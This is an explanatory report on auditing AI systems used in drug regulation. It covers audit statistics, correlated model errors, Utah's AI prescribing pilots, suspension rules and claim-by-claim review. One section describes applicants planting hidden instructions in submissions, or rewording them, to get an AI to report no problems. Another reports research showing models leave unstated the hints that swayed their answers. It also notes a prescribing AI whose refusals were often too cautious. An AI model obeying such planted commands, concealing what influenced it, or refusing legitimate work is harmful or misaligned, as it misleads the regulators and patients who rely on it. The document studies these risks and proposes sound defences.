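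If an audit of 600 cleared items finds no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be 0.5 percent, or 48 missed problems among the 9,600 cleared items. In that case the AI would have caught 86 percent of the problems. If the audit covers only 60 items and finds no errors, the rate could be 5 percent, or 480 missed problems, which is more than the AI found. An announcement that an audit found no errors means very little unless the agency also says how many items it checked.

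### Estimating the total from two checkers

A random audit takes a lot of work because auditors spend most of their time on items with nothing wrong. Comparing the findings of two checkers who searched the same material takes less work. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this method for proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*).

Suppose a reviewer finds 40 problems and the AI finds 30, including 20 that the reviewer also found. The AI found half of the reviewer's 40, so it apparently finds about half of all problems. Its 30 would then be half of a total of 60. Together they found 50 different problems, which leaves about 10 that neither found. In general, if the two checkers find *a* and *b* problems and share *c* of them, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

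False alarms inflate this estimate. If five of the AI's 30 findings were not real, the total would be 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50 instead of 60. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate animal populations from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that errors in reading the samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. The agency should therefore confirm every finding before it counts any. It must also recognize when the two checkers describe the same problem in different words, because each missed match also inflates the estimate.

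A more serious weakness is that the formula works only if the checkers' errors are independent. Suppose there are 120 problems, and 60 of them are too well disguised for either checker to find. Of the other 60, the reviewer finds 40 and the AI finds 30, including 20 that both find. The counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, half the true total.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions to estimate how many actions all three had missed. When each log lost records at random, the 95 percent interval contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more common for actions that one of the logs could not record. The interval now contained the true number only 19 percent of the time but was barely wider, so the result gave no sign of the failure. The estimate's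 reliability depends on how the checkers work, which the agency has to establish separately.

### Why two language models fail together

If an agency short of reviewers uses a second language model as the second checker, that model may miss the same errors as the first. Developers train different models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so a mild description of a serious event that misleads one model may also mislead another. And if both models get their passages from the same search software, neither can identify a death on a page that the search missed.

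*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but counting votes did not reveal which one. People's errors overlap less, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

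Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of AI models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time. At that rate, a regulator that treated unanimity as proof would be wrong in about one in 11 unanimous cases.

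Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both accept

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

For the safety check, the false claim is that an incomplete summary is complete. Suppose each of two AIs misses 6 percent of omissions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.36 percent of omissions. Using one method of reading verdicts from models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, both AIs would miss 2.4 percent and 1.8 percent of omissions, respectively, and even the lower rate is five times the independent one.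 In their data, pairing models from different families rather than the same family hardly affected how often both were wrong. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another, because the accuracy of the individual models mattered more than who had made them.

They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The agency asks each model about two opposite statements, such as "the summary reports every serious liver event" and "the summary leaves out a serious liver event". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors. The check missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. The check takes little effort and is worth running, but passing it doesn't show that a file is sound.

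A second model can still help find errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), three models reviewed research papers using the same software. All three marked only about a third of the paragraphs that at least one of them marked, so each added something, although some of the marks may have been false alarms. Human reviewers mostly marked different paragraphs from the AI systems, so adding a person is better for finding problems than adding a second model. But this difference also makes the two-checker estimate less reliable, because checkers who look for different things will share few findings and the estimated total will be too high.

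Most of these tests used general questions and models that are no longer the strongest, so the correlations in drug review could be higher or lower. An agency can measure the correlation by running both AIs on its seeded files and counting the omissions both miss.

### Combining AI ratings with human reviews

Developers often compare an AI's ratings with experts' ratings once and then rely on the AI alone. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes keeping the human ratings and using them to correct the AI's. The AI rates every item, and people rate a random sample. The agency sets each item's chance of selection in advance. When a person disagrees with the AI, the correction counts more if the item was unlikely to be selected.

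The audit of 10,000 items can serve as an example. The AI reported 400 problems, and reviewers checked all of them, so each of the 100 false alarms counts once. Auditors searched only one in 16 of the cleared items, so each of the six misses they found counts 16 times. The estimated number of real problems is

400 − 100 + (6 × 16) = 396.

Because the agency controls the sampling, this estimate is right on average even if the AI is bad at the task, though it will be less precise.

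How much human work the AI saves depends on R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the AI's ratings predict. Kim considers a study that would need 200 human ratings without an AI. If R² is 0.7 and the AI rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. More AI ratings would hardly reduce that number, because it can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60. If R² is 0.1, the AI saves almost no human ratings. For the AI in the audit example, R² is about 0.55, so it could save at most a little over half of the human ratings needed to estimate how common omissions are.

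People should rate more items of the kinds that the AI handles badly. In another of Kim's examples, 94 human ratings divided well between two groups of items gave the same precision as 195 divided badly. But a regulator that doesn't know where its AI is weak can divide the ratings evenly and lose little, since the best division needed at most 13 percent fewer ratings than an even one.

The method treats the human ratings as correct, so it can't detect problems that people also overlook. It also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the agency will check too few items. Its most important limit is that it estimates how many problems exist without finding them. In the example, the agency would know that about 90 problems remained among the 9,000 cleared items that nobody had checked, but not which items had them.

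### Staged release in Utah

A regulator can also limit the damage from undetected errors by withdrawing human review gradually. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels from a short list to adults with mild or moderate acne. The state has relaxed some of its rules for 12 months, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says this is not an endorsement.

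ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one doctor in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports the ABC version.

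The table shows what the state could conclude if doctors found no serious errors. It assumes one prescription per patient and, for the last stage, 1,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Cases checked | Serious error rate that a clean result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors approve first | 100 | 3% |
| A doctor reviews every case afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| A doctor reviews a monthly sample | 100 a month | 3% for any one month |

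The last stage provides weaker evidence about each month than the stage before it, even though far more patients may be using the AI by then. If the AI made ten serious errors in a month, a 10 percent sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Nine months with no serious errors in the sample would lower the highest plausible rate of such errors to 0.33 percent, but only if the AI and its patients had stayed much the same.

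To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. An AI that agreed with doctors on 95 of 100 prescriptions could have a true agreement rate from 89 to 98 percent. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 percent chance of seriously harming none of 500 patients. Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Agreement can overstate accuracy if the clinicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view.

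An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, shows why the method of counting matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on reviews by the company's own doctors. The doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. The figure rose to 97 percent when the company also counted renewals that a second doctor accepted after the first had asked for more information. Second doctors looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the figure.

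The Doctronic review examined the AI's refusals as well as its approvals, so it could find problems that a check of renewals alone would have missed. The AI declined to renew 28 percent of prescriptions, and doctors considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious.

A medicines regulator could use the same stages, but it would learn much more slowly. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream will notice within days or weeks and can tell a doctor through the app. The regulator gets no such report when an AI overlooks a death in a dataset. Even a first stage of 100 submissions would take about two years' worth of the FDA's novel drugs.

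### Applicants who write for the machine

Companies change how they write when they know an AI will read their submissions, and some of these changes are useful. In *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA’s new AI tool*, Tsang quotes an executive at a submission software company who advises removing ambiguous language because it can confuse the model. This also helps human reviewers. Another executive asked whether Elsa might flag animal findings that a person would recognize as normal, in which case study reports would have to explain them in advance.

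A company could also run a commercial model on its draft summary and reword the summary until the model stopped reporting problems. This may break no rule and leave no false statement in the text. But the agency measured its AI's miss rate on summaries that nobody had adjusted this way, so the rate would no longer apply. The same problem could arise by accident if a company used the agency's model to write the summary, because a model that treats an event as unimportant when writing may do so again when checking.

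An applicant could cheat by hiding instructions to the AI in a file, for example in white text, a comment or the metadata. A language model receives its own instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that appears in a document. The page would look ordinary to a human reviewer even if it contained a command to report no problems.

No single defence against hidden commands is enough, but several are easy to add. Before the AI reads a file, software can remove comments and metadata and compare the file's text with an image of the page to find words that a human reader would not see. The agency can tell the model to treat everything in a submission as evidence and never as an instruction, although models don't always follow this rule. It should also prevent an AI that reads submissions from sending messages, changing records or approving anything, so that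 a hidden command can at worst corrupt a report.

Two other measures help against both careful rewording and hidden commands. The AI can build its list of serious events from the study data before it opens the summary, so the company's wording is less likely to influence the list. The agency can also plant an obvious omission in a copy of the submission and run the AI on it. If an AI that nearly always finds such omissions misses this one, someone should read the submission closely. The agency should keep its prompts and test files secret and tell applicants that it will treat hidden instructions as an attempt to mislead it.

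### Errors that pass from step to step

A small mistake by an AI agent can affect many later steps of its work. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a mistake on a routine question about a molecule's side effects and then kept going.

In the safety check, an agent might find the latest dataset, extract the serious events, group them by organ, look for each group in the summary and write a report. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole sequence is right about 90 percent of the time. With ten steps, the figure falls to 82 percent. Testing the steps separately can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it is.

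Errors in early steps are also the hardest to see in the final report. Suppose the agent opens a version of the dataset saved before the last 200 patients finished the trial. It then extracts, groups and compares the events correctly, and its report matches its list of events. An auditor who checks the report against that list will find nothing wrong, even if two of the 200 patients died. Auditors therefore have to start from the original data, not from the agent's list.

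Simple checks between steps can stop many of these mistakes. Ordinary software can compare the number of patients in the dataset with the number in the trial report, and the number of deaths extracted with the number recorded. If the totals differ, the agent should stop and pass the file to a person. A second language model can look for problems that these counts don't cover, but if it sees only the first agent's list, it will repeat the first agent's error.

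### When to suspend the AI and what to recheck

An agency should decide, before anyone has a stake in the answer, what will make it stop using the AI. For the acne pilot, Utah requires the company to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report suspends automatic prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. An equivalent rule for the safety check would return the work to reviewers after a single missed death, until the agency understands the cause.

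Less serious misses need a numerical limit. Suppose the agency will tolerate a missed problem in 0.5 percent of cleared items but not in 1 percent, and it audits 600 items at a time.

| The agency suspends the AI if auditors find | Chance of suspension at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of suspension at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 35% | 85% |
| 7 or more misses | 3% | 39% |

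The lower limit often stops an acceptable AI, and the higher limit usually fails to stop an unacceptable one. The agency could use both, starting a larger audit after four misses and suspending the AI immediately after seven. The six misses in the earlier example would then lead to a larger audit. The agency should also start a larger audit if the number of problems the AI reports falls suddenly, or if hidden instructions are found in a submission.

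Someone who doesn't benefit from the time the AI saves should have the power to suspend it. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state's AI office, which had negotiated the pilot, declined and found the system to be "operating safely at the standard of care", according to Hooper Lundy, a law firm. The office said doctors were still overseeing the AI's work at that stage. It may well have been right, but it was judging its own programme. A limit agreed in advance would have given both sides something to measure the pilot against.

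Suspending the AI protects future applicants and patients, but its earlier misses are still in the files. Suppose the agency extends its audit to 2,400 cleared items and finds 24 missed problems. Another 72 or so probably remain in the 7,200 cleared items not yet audited. At the pace of the earlier audit, auditing those items would take 720 working days, or more than three years of one person's time.

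Finding the cause of an error can greatly reduce how much reviewers have to recheck. If the AI failed because it misread one data file format, and a tenth of the submissions used that format, reviewers could recheck those submissions in about 72 days. They should first search a sample of the other submissions to confirm that the fault is confined to that format. If nobody can find the cause, the agency has to assume that any submission the AI cleared may be affected.

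After suspending an AI, the agency should first recheck applications still under review, because it can correct those before anyone takes the drug. It should then recheck medicines already on sale, starting with those with the most patients or the most serious suspected harms. Reviewers should also reopen refusals that relied on a problem the AI had reported, since a false alarm may have kept a useful drug from patients. A second AI can help decide which files to search first, but it should not clear any of them, because it may miss the same problems as the suspended AI.

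For each omission they find, reviewers should ask whether the missing information would have changed the decision or the label. Many omissions will make no difference, but where one does, the agency can require a new warning, ask the company for another study or withdraw the drug. Before using the AI again, the agency should test the corrected version on files its developers have not seen, and then repeat the shadow trial.

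## Checking the AI's reasoning against the legal test for approval

In the safety check, each of the AI's answers is either right or wrong, so auditors can count its errors. An AI that drafts a review of whether a drug works produces an argument, which can fail even if every sentence in it is true. To check the argument, someone has to compare each claim with what the law requires.

### The elements of substantial evidence

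Section 505(d) of the US drug statute (21 U.S.C. 355(d)) defines substantial evidence, and FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) quotes the definition in full. The definition requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by experts with suitable training and experience, and the test is what such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude about the drug's effect. The FDA may also accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence.

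The regulation behind this definition, 21 CFR 314.126, lists seven characteristics of an adequate and well-controlled study. They are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that improves by itself, the placebo effect or biased observation. In the table below, the first two columns summarize FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), and the last two show one way to divide the checking between software and people.

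| Characteristic | What the study needs | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A clear aim and a stated method of analysis | Whether the protocol and the report give the same aim and method | Whether the company had a good reason for any change |
| Comparison | A design that allows a valid comparison with a control | The type of control and the length of treatment | Whether the control suits the disease |
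| Patients | Assurance that they have the disease | Whether each patient met the entry criteria | Whether the criteria identify the disease |
| Assignment | A method that limits bias, usually randomization | Whether the groups are similar in age, sex and severity | Whether a remaining difference matters |
| Bias | Precautions such as blinding | Whether the protocol includes them | Whether patients could guess their treatment |
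| Outcomes | Well-defined and reliable measures | Whether staff took the measurements on schedule | Whether the measure reflects anything patients care about |
| Analysis | An analysis adequate to assess the drug's effect | Whether the calculation gives the same result again | Whether its assumptions about missing data are plausible |

A study can have all seven characteristics in its protocol and still not count. The FDA's draft gives two examples, both randomized, blinded, placebo-controlled trials. In one, so many patients drop out that the missing data could bias the result. In the other, the drug's effects reveal who is taking it, and knowing the treatment can influence the main outcome, which is how far patients walk in six minutes. An AI that read only the protocols would miss both problems.

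A study can also count without one of the usual features. The director of the FDA's drug centre may waive any of the seven criteria for a particular study. The regulation also allows comparison with past patients in special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality. FDA staff recommended accelerated approval of the cancer drug olaparib because 34 percent of patients responded in a study with no control group, according to review excerpts in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Software that required a placebo group would have rejected that study.

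Trials that compare a new drug with an existing one need particular care. If patients do equally well on both, either both drugs worked or neither did. To tell which, a reviewer has to look at earlier trials of the existing drug against a placebo and decide whether it would have worked in these patients too.

The FDA also has to judge whether the effect is large enough to be clinically meaningful. In the same dataset, the director who reviewed nintedanib, a drug for a scarring lung disease, wrote that nobody knew how large an effect on lung capacity had to be to matter to patients. He still found a "convincing benefit" and recommended approval. An AI could report both statements correctly without being able to calculate whether the benefit was large enough.

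The June draft would make such judgments more important. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA used to expect two adequate and well-controlled trials by default and treated a single trial as the exception. The draft focuses on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Someone then has to decide how closely related the diseases are and how persuasive the single trial is.

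The draft also notes that the risk of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends on how likely it was to work before the trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and 100 of the drugs work. At the usual statistical threshold, 2.5 percent of the 900 ineffective drugs, or about 22, will appear to work. If the trials also detect 90 of the 100 effective drugs, about one in five apparent successes is false. If 500 of the drugs work and the trials detect the same share of them, only about one in 37 is false. Software can do this arithmetic, but a scientist has to estimate how likely the drug was to work before the trial.

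European assessors ask a broader question, because EU law combines efficacy and safety in one benefit-risk balance. Their reports describe the drug's favourable and unfavourable effects, with the uncertainties about each, and then explain how the two compare. An auditor can check these descriptions against the data much as in an American review. The comparison depends on how much importance the committee gives each effect, so the auditor can only check that the committee stated its reasons and considered every effect in the report.

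### Whether the "experts" must be human

The statute's phrase about what experts could conclude has two plausible readings. Under the first, a qualified person has to judge the evidence. Training and experience, in the ordinary sense, are human qualifications, and Congress can't have been thinking of software when it wrote the definition in 1962. The word "responsibly" also suggests someone who can answer for the conclusion. If no expert has considered the evidence, the approval rests on a guess about what experts would have concluded.

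Under the second reading, the phrase sets a quality standard for the evidence. Courts similarly judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, without having to find such a person and ask. The word "could" supports this reading because it refers to a conclusion that experts might reach, whether or not any has. The grammar also supports it, because the "experts" in the definition are those who carry out the investigations, and the definition does not mention the agency's reviewers.

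Two older disputes show that the opinions of real experts are not enough to establish that a drug is effective. In *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler* (1986), drug companies submitted 31 studies, and their experts testified that the studies showed the drugs to be effective. The judge at the FDA's hearing reviewed the studies and found that none was adequate and well-controlled, according to the opinion on Justia. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a drug is "generally recognized" as effective only if the consensus among experts is based on substantial evidence.

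Both disputes fit the second reading, because the quality of the studies mattered more than the experts' agreement. But human experts had examined the evidence in both, so neither dispute shows that an agency can do without human experts.

The second reading fits the words better, though no court appears to have applied the phrase to an AI. If the standard is what qualified experts could fairly conclude, the agency still has to ask some of them whether the AI's conclusions qualify. It could show a panel conclusions written by AI and by people, without saying which were which, and ask whether each one follows from the evidence. This is a fairer test than checking for a single right answer, because responsible experts can disagree. An AI that passed would have shown that it can apply the definition, but the official who signs would still hold the power to approve the drug.

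### How to audit a review claim by claim

An audit treats the AI's review as a list of claims to verify. The auditor should:

1. Split the review into claims that are each true or false on their own.
2. Link every claim to a legal element and to an exact passage or dataset.
3. Confirm that the source exists and is the latest version.
4. Confirm that the source supports the claim as worded.
5. Recompute every number from the trial data.
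6. Look for contrary evidence that the review left out.
7. Mark each step that rests on judgment and have a named reviewer decide it.

Splitting a review accurately is difficult. The dataset on Hugging Face divides real FDA reviews into single concerns, each with an exact quotation, a summary and a topic. It is a useful model for the first two steps, but some entries contain errors. In one from the review of the diabetes drug Trulicity, the quotation breaks off at "I recommend against", so the summary can't include what the reviewer opposed. Another entry lists a toxicity finding from a monkey study under product quality. An exact quotation can therefore be incomplete or assigned to the wrong legal element.

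The fourth step catches mistakes that a search for invented references would miss. If a review says that a drug works in adults and cites a trial that enrolled nobody over 65, the citation is real but the claim is too broad. In the test of AI on drug labels, Xiong and colleagues found that models often cited plausible but incomplete passages. They recommend checking whether the cited text supports each claim, which the test's citation scores did not measure.

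Ordinary software can recompute most of the numbers, but the auditor has to check which patients each number includes. Suppose 85 of the 170 patients who finished a trial improved, and another 30 patients dropped out. The success rate is 50 percent among those who finished and 42.5 percent if every dropout counts as a failure. Both calculations are correct, and the review should use the one that the company specified before the trial.

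To look for contrary evidence, the auditor has to start from the submission, which lists the trials the review should have considered. Each trial's protocol shows which outcomes the review should have considered. The company may have left a trial off its list, so the auditor should also check public trial registers and the FDA's own records, which exist because companies must apply to the agency before testing a new drug on people in the United States.

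If a review contains 300 claims and each takes ten minutes to verify, the audit takes 50 hours. An agency could save time by checking every claim that the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest. But a sample of claims can't reveal an omitted trial, because the review contains no claim about it. The search for contrary evidence therefore has to cover the whole list of trials in every audit.

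### An accurate review that omits a failed trial

Suppose an AI writes this short review of a drug to prevent migraine:

> Trial 101 tested whether the drug reduces the number of days with migraine. It randomly assigned 400 adults with migraine to the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew who received which. Patients recorded their symptoms every evening in an electronic diary. The drug group had 1.2 fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 2.0). The FDA has already approved the drug for cluster headache, a closely related condition, on the basis of an earlier trial. Together, the two trials provide substantial evidence that the drug prevents migraine.

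The auditor splits it into nine claims.

| Claim | Legal element | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial aimed to show fewer migraine days | Objectives | Protocol | Supported |
| It compared the drug with a placebo | Comparison | Protocol | Supported |
| The 400 adults had migraine | Patients | Patient data | Supported |
| Assignment was random | Assignment | Randomization list | Supported |
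| Patients and doctors did not know who took the drug | Bias | Protocol and pharmacy records | Supported |
| Patients kept a daily diary | Outcomes | Diary data | Supported, but its reliability is a judgment |
| The drug group had 1.2 fewer migraine days | Analysis | Trial data | Same result when recomputed |
| The FDA approved the drug for a closely related condition | Confirmatory evidence | The FDA's earlier review | Approval confirmed, but how closely related is a judgment |
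| The two trials provide substantial evidence | The conclusion experts could fairly reach | All relevant trials | Not supported |

Every citation is real, and the first eight claims hold up. The last claim fails because the submission also lists Trial 102, which the review omits. That trial had the same design and 1,000 patients, and the drug group had only 0.1 fewer migraine days than the placebo group (95 percent confidence interval, −0.4 to 0.6).

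If experts consider one day a month the smallest worthwhile benefit, Trial 102 rules out a worthwhile benefit in its patients. Under the FDA's draft, such a trial could call the successful one into question unless there is "a clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. Combining the two trials, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a benefit of about 0.4 days, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.8. But if the drug worked equally well in both trials, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so the average may hide a real difference in the drug's effect.

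The omission also makes Trial 101's success look more convincing than it is. An ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work by luck in one trial, but almost a 5 percent chance of doing so in at least one of two.

In finding Trial 102, the audit has established only that the review's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence the review discusses. Whether the FDA should approve the drug is still open. Perhaps a manufacturing fault left too little of the drug in Trial 102's tablets, in which case Trial 101 might still be persuasive. A reviewer has to examine the failed trial and decide what it means for approval.

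If the review had passed, the audit would have shown that the review's claims were true and that it had considered every trial the auditor could find. The audit could not show that people had made the judgments well, that the AI would do as well on the next submission, or how the AI reached its conclusion. Reading the AI's own explanation only partly reveals how it did so.

### Why an AI's explanation is weak evidence

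A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps, often called a chain of thought, may differ from how the model actually reached its answer, even though they look like a record of it. The model produces the steps the same way it produces the answer, one piece at a time, and training usually rewards a correct answer whether or not the steps mention everything that influenced it.

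Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options, and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the hint appeared in the reasoning as little as 25 percent of the time, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). Developers have since replaced both models, but experiments on newer ones have found similar omissions.

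Young tested 12 models on 498 questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, though the models differed widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although related words appeared in 93 percent of its reasoning. An agency that buys a model should therefore ask whether its reviewers will see the full reasoning, only a summary, or just the answer.

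Young's figures are rough. He searched for words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint, and he could have missed hints that a model paraphrased. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. Results in this research also depend a good deal on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7 percent of the reasoning was faithful by one method and 82.6 percent by another.

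In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) tested models in conditions closer to how an AI would work on a submission. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool, as if an agent had opened a file. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model would have to infer the preference. The researchers included only cases where the same model had not taken a firm position without the information.

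When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to follow it if the information came from a tool rather than a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure, and it changed the gap between tools and user messages by at most seven points.

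An AI reviewing a drug gets most of its information from files, much of it raw material. Suppose a company's cover letter calls the drug a breakthrough, and this makes the AI assess a weak trial more favourably. These results suggest that the AI might discuss only the trial's design in its reasoning and never mention the letter. Gema and colleagues tested preferences, not scientific evidence, so the size of the effect in a drug review is unknown.

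Other experiments suggest that the hint can influence a model before it writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes work in which Mirtaheri and Belkin measured a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, then used those measurements to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another AI that had read all the reasoning. Young also cites research by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that has little effect on it.

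A model's written reasoning can still affect its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasons into models' reasoning, such as a claim that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. These reasons influenced what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

An AI's reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the AI cites the company's reputation as a reason to trust a trial, the agency has found something to investigate. But the reputation may have influenced the answer even if the AI cites only good scientific reasons.

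### Changing one fact at a time

An agency can test what influences an AI without relying on its explanation by changing one fact in a submission, running the AI again and comparing the two conclusions. Only some changes should affect the conclusion.

| Change to the migraine submission | Expected effect on the AI's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Trial 102 succeeds instead of failing | More favourable |
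| Patients in Trial 101 choose their own treatment | Less favourable |
| A third of the drug group in Trial 101 drops out | Less favourable |
| A different company makes the drug | None |
| The trials appear in a different order | None |
| The cover letter calls the drug a breakthrough | None |

The first change would help explain the faulty migraine review. If the AI writes the same review whether Trial 102 succeeds or fails, the trial does not affect the AI's conclusion, regardless of its stated reasoning. The agency could then give the AI the Trial 102 report directly to find out whether the search software had missed it.

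The agency has to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it runs the AI on 200 submissions, then runs it again with each company's name replaced by that of a famous manufacturer, and the conclusion changes in 20 cases. If 20 conclusions also change when the agency runs identical files twice, the name may have had no effect. But if 16 of the 20 changes favour the famous company and four go against it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven only about 1 percent of the time.

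Making the altered files takes care. To change a trial's result, the testers have to change the patient data, the tables and every sentence that mentions the result, or the AI may react to the inconsistency. A company's name may appear in headers, file names and the codes for its drugs. Even if the testers remove all of these, a model may recognize a well-known drug from its chemical structure and associate it with the company.

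An AI can also respond correctly to a change for the wrong reason. If a trial's description is changed to say that patients chose their own treatment, the AI might give the trial less weight because it accounts for the resulting bias, or because the word "randomized", which is common in successful applications, is missing. To distinguish the two, the testers can keep the random assignment but describe it differently, for instance by writing that a computer-generated list determined each patient's treatment. The AI's conclusion should then stay the same.

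No agency can test every fact this way. Ten facts have 45 possible pairs, and two facts can matter together even when neither matters alone. For example, a small trial might be convincing if nobody dropped out but unconvincing if many did. Testers should start with the legal elements and with improper influences, such as the company's size, and add other facts when an audit finds an error the tests did not predict.

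### Human reviewers also rationalize

One objection is that human explanations are unreliable too. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A drug reviewer may likewise form a view of an application early and look for reasons afterwards. If the agency accepts that reviewer's written reasons, it may seem unfair to reject an AI's.

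The objection is right that sincere, sensible reasons don't prove how a person reached a conclusion. Courts review an agency's stated reasons without examining anyone's brain. A human-written review that left out Trial 102 would be just as misleading as the AI's, so the agency should audit at least a sample of human reviews in the same way.

A supervisor can question a human reviewer over several months, but asking an AI to explain itself may only produce more text of the same kind as its original reasoning. A hidden preference in one AI could also affect every application it reviews.

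The AI does have the advantage of being much easier to test than a human reviewer. An agency can run it on hundreds of altered submissions without earlier runs affecting the results, whereas a reviewer who has spent months on an application will recognize it when it comes back with a different company's name. The agency could give the two versions to different reviewers, but it would need many of them to separate the effect of the name from ordinary differences of opinion. The same experiment on an AI requires little more than computing time and file preparation, so an agency has little excuse for relying on the AI's explanation instead.

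## Keeping records and answering challenges

An agency that runs an AI twice on the same submission may get two different reviews. If the company later disputes the outcome, someone has to establish which review the decision was based on and what a person did with it.

### Whether an AI repeats its own verdict

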